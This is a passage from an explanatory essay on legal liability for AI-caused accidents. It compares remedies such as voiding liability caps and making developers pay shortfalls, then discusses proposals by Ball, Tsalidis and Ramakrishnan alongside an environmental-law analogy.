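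The reform does nothing if the deployer has no such claim, for instance because it made the mistake itself. The table compares the remedies in a case where existing law lets the victims sue only the deployer, which has $15 million, while the developer has $60 billion. It leaves out insurance.

| Remedy | Victims collect: $2 billion accident, faulty model | Victims collect: $2 billion accident, deployer's mistake | Victims collect: $200 billion accident, faulty model |
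|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a $2 million cap | $17 million | $15 million | $17 million |
| Void the cap | $2 billion | $15 million | About $60 billion |
| Developer pays the shortfall | $2 billion | $2 billion | About $60 billion |
| Only the developer is liable | $2 billion | $2 billion | $60 billion |
| Friedman's plan alone | $17 million | $15 million | $17 million |
| Developer pays the shortfall, then its rivals do | $2 billion | $2 billion | Up to $200 billion |

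Residual liability also looks least fair in the middle column, because the developer pays for a mistake it didn't make. The economic defence is that the developer can charge risky customers more or refuse them, but this works only if it could have known about the risk.

America's toxic waste law shows that lawmakers can protect victims without rewriting every contract. Dent (1991) writes in *Limited Liability in Environmental Law* that firms may agree among themselves who will pay for a cleanup, but those agreements don't bind the government. A company that hires a contractor to dispose of its waste is liable if the contractor does the job badly, even if it chose the contractor carefully. The company can then try to recover the money under the contract.

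Some campaigners want a similar approach to AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, complains that developers use business contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states by Tsalidis (2026), would allow joint and several liability along the whole chain. Victims would be more likely to collect, but a firm with a tiny share of the blame could have to pay everything. Hay and Spier raise the same worry about the Oklahoma City bombing, asking whether the sellers of the fertiliser and fuel and the company that rented out the truck should all have been liable. In AI, the equivalent might be a cloud provider that only rented out the chips.

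Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes nearly the opposite. Developers could choose to be certified by government-approved private bodies. In return, they would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. If a customer couldn't pay damages, its victims would then have no tort claim against a certified developer, so their safety would depend on how strict the certifiers were. Certifiers that competed for developers' business might be tempted to be lenient.

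Ramakrishnan (2026) doubts that any liability rule is enough on its own, and calls tort law "actively perverse" in some respects as a way to govern the most advanced AI. For example, poor record-keeping gives downloaded models an advantage. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks before an accident, when it doesn't yet matter which firm could pay.
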